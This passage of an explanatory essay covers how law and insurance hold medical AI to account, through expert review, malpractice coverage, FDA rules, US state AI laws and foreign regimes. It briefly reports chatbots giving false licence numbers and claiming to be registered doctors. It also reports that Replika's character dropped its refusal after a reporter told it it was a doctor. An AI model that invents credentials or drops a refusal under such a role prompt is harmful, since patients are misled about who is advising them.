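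The same standard can leave the patient with nobody to sue successfully. If most competent doctors miss an error, as they did with the AI-drafted patient messages, a doctor who also misses it has a good argument that the mistake was reasonable. Review then doesn't provide the accountability that was supposed to justify it. Courts can hold that a whole profession's habits are careless, but they rarely do in medicine.

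The fairest arrangement is to hold each party liable for what it controls. The pharmacist should answer for ignoring what was on the screen, the hospital for how many doses it expects one person to check in an hour, and the software company for hiding the date. US employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so the hospital often pays even when the pharmacist is at fault, but the pharmacist can still lose their licence.

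### Malpractice insurance

Insurers can make hospitals keep expert review even where no statute requires it. A malpractice policy normally covers the professional services of the clinicians it insures. An insurer can exclude fully autonomous AI, so that the policy pays a claim over a wrong dose if a pharmacist approved it, but not if software sent it straight to the ward.

Suppose that unreviewed doses lead to a $3 million claim once in ten years, or $300,000 a year on average, and that the pharmacists' checks cost $200,000 a year. If the hospital's insurance policy covers every dose, dropping the checks saves the hospital $200,000 a year, at least until the insurer raises the premium. If the policy excludes unreviewed doses, the hospital must pay those claims itself, so dropping the checks loses it an average of $100,000 a year.

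If an insurer asks only for a signature, the review may still be poor, because the hospital has little financial reason to give its pharmacist enough time to read. Insurers could ask how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch, much as they ask factories about sprinklers.

Insurers don't have to exclude AI from malpractice coverage. Doctronic, which renews prescriptions in Utah, announced that it had bought malpractice insurance covering its software. Pricing coverage for an autonomous system gives an insurer a reason to measure the system's errors, which it wouldn't need to do if it excluded the system.

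### Federal medical device law

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. The agency doesn't have to accept the maker's stated intention. Cooley explains that it can look at a product's design, advertising and actual use, and that a disclaimer alone doesn't exempt the product from regulation.

Unlike the other forms of enforcement, review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes before anyone is hurt. A company may need to show the FDA that its software works before selling it, but nobody then has to approve each answer the software gives. Federal law exempts some clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, if they can check the reasoning behind the recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover a chatbot that diagnoses patients.

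In principle, the FDA could act against many health chatbots. When Mondaq described the Pennsylvania suit, the agency had not taken enforcement action against any patient-facing chatbots or issued specific guidance on them. Cooley attributes this inaction to timing and limited resources, not to a lack of legal authority. General-purpose chatbots are also hard to authorise because they have no single task to test.

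### State laws written for AI

Holland & Knight counts 20 states that had enacted AI laws affecting healthcare by mid-2026. The laws that matter most for expert review restrict professional titles, require independent judgement or limit AI therapy.

| Type | Law | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titles | California AB 489 | AI may not imply that a licensed human is providing the care or advice | 1 January 2026 |
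| Titles | Oregon HB 2748 | AI may not use nursing titles | 1 January 2026 |
| Titles and practice | Delaware HB 191 | AI may not use titles such as "doctor", hold a licence or practise medicine | Enacted in 2026 |
| Independent judgement | California AB 1979 | Licensed providers must use their own judgement when AI informs care | Signed in 2026; normally 1 January 2027 for a law of this kind |
| Therapy | Nevada AB 406 | Companies may not offer AI that is programmed to provide mental healthcare | 1 July 2025 |
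| Therapy | Illinois HB 1806 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, with limits on how they use AI | August 2025 |
| Therapy | Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont | Bans on AI therapy chatbots | Passed in 2026; dates vary |

Bans on chatbots claiming professional titles are the easiest rules to enforce, because an investigator can ask a chatbot whether it's a doctor and save the reply. But they don't cover bad advice from a chatbot that admits to being software. New York's senate passed a bill in May that would also prevent companies from avoiding liability by telling users they are talking to a chatbot. It sets penalties of up to $15,000 a day, or about $5.5 million a year, which would ruin a small company but have little effect on OpenAI. The bill was awaiting action in the state assembly when the law firm Dechert described it.

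AB 1979 comes closest to a general review requirement. It also bars AI from performing licensed clinical functions by itself and applies California's medical confidentiality law to businesses that offer consumer health chatbots. Adequate review is hard to prove, because a log of approvals can't show that the reviewer used independent judgement. Holland & Knight advises companies that nominal or delayed review, or review by someone who can't change the recommendation, may not protect them.

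Illinois allows licensed therapists to use an AI-generated treatment plan after reviewing and approving it, but prohibits them from letting AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, even if they read the transcripts closely. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

### China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

China has one of the clearest bans on AI acting as a doctor. Under trial rules for online medical care that its National Health Commission issued in 2022, AI software may not pose as a doctor or replace one in providing care. The treating doctor must write each prescription personally, and the rules strictly forbid automatic prescriptions by AI. Doctronic's refills would be illegal under these rules. But the rules govern medical institutions that treat patients online, so it isn't clear that they cover a general chatbot that someone asks about a headache.

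The European Union's new product liability directive may matter more to an injured patient than its AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. When a case is too technically complex for the patient to prove, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. Companies can't use their terms of service to exclude this liability.

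European patients harmed by a chatbot's wrong advice could still be unable to claim compensation under product liability law. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product even though it had printed advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The new product liability directive also excludes pure information. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's dosing advice is information, like the newspaper column, or the output of faulty software.

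British law is narrower than Pennsylvania's. It reserves certain acts, such as prescribing, for registered professionals, but doesn't generally forbid others from giving medical advice. The Medical Act 1983 makes it an offence to pretend "wilfully and falsely" to be a registered doctor. Emilie's claim to be registered with the General Medical Council was false, but prosecutors would have to show that someone made it wilfully, and the company could argue that nobody chose those words.

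### Few cases and persistent violations

The Pennsylvania suit has not ended false licence claims even among role-playing sites. A month after the state sued, Spotlight PA obtained false Pennsylvania licence numbers from characters on five other sites. Replika's character at first refused to give medical advice and told the reporter to see a healthcare provider, but it supplied a licence number after the reporter told the character that it was a doctor. Replika said it had taken measures to address the concerns in the lawsuit.

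Pennsylvania's Shapiro Administration has set up a page where residents can report such chatbots. The page helps only with violations people can recognise, and most AI health answers involve no false credentials. Emilie had only 45,500 interactions, while OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health and wellness questions every week. One board action and a handful of state suits don't amount to supervision of that activity. They are more likely to work by deterring companies, as the settlements with families may have done.

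Critics usually object that stricter laws deter the wrong companies. After Illinois restricted AI therapy, the therapy app Ash stopped serving people there, but they could still discuss their depression with a general chatbot that wasn't designed for therapy. A ban on products marketed as therapy can therefore push people towards products with less clinical input. Supporters can reply that a company should prove a therapy product is safe before offering it to people in crisis, and that Illinois still lets therapists use AI for support tasks.

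The objection is strongest against bans that apply even when an expert reviews the output, such as Illinois' rule on therapeutic conversations. Instead of such a ban, a state could let a company offer the product once it had passed an independent test, with doctors reviewing its early cases, as Utah does when it waives its licensing rules. The objection is much weaker against bans on chatbots claiming professional titles, because patients lose nothing useful when a chatbot stops inventing licence numbers.
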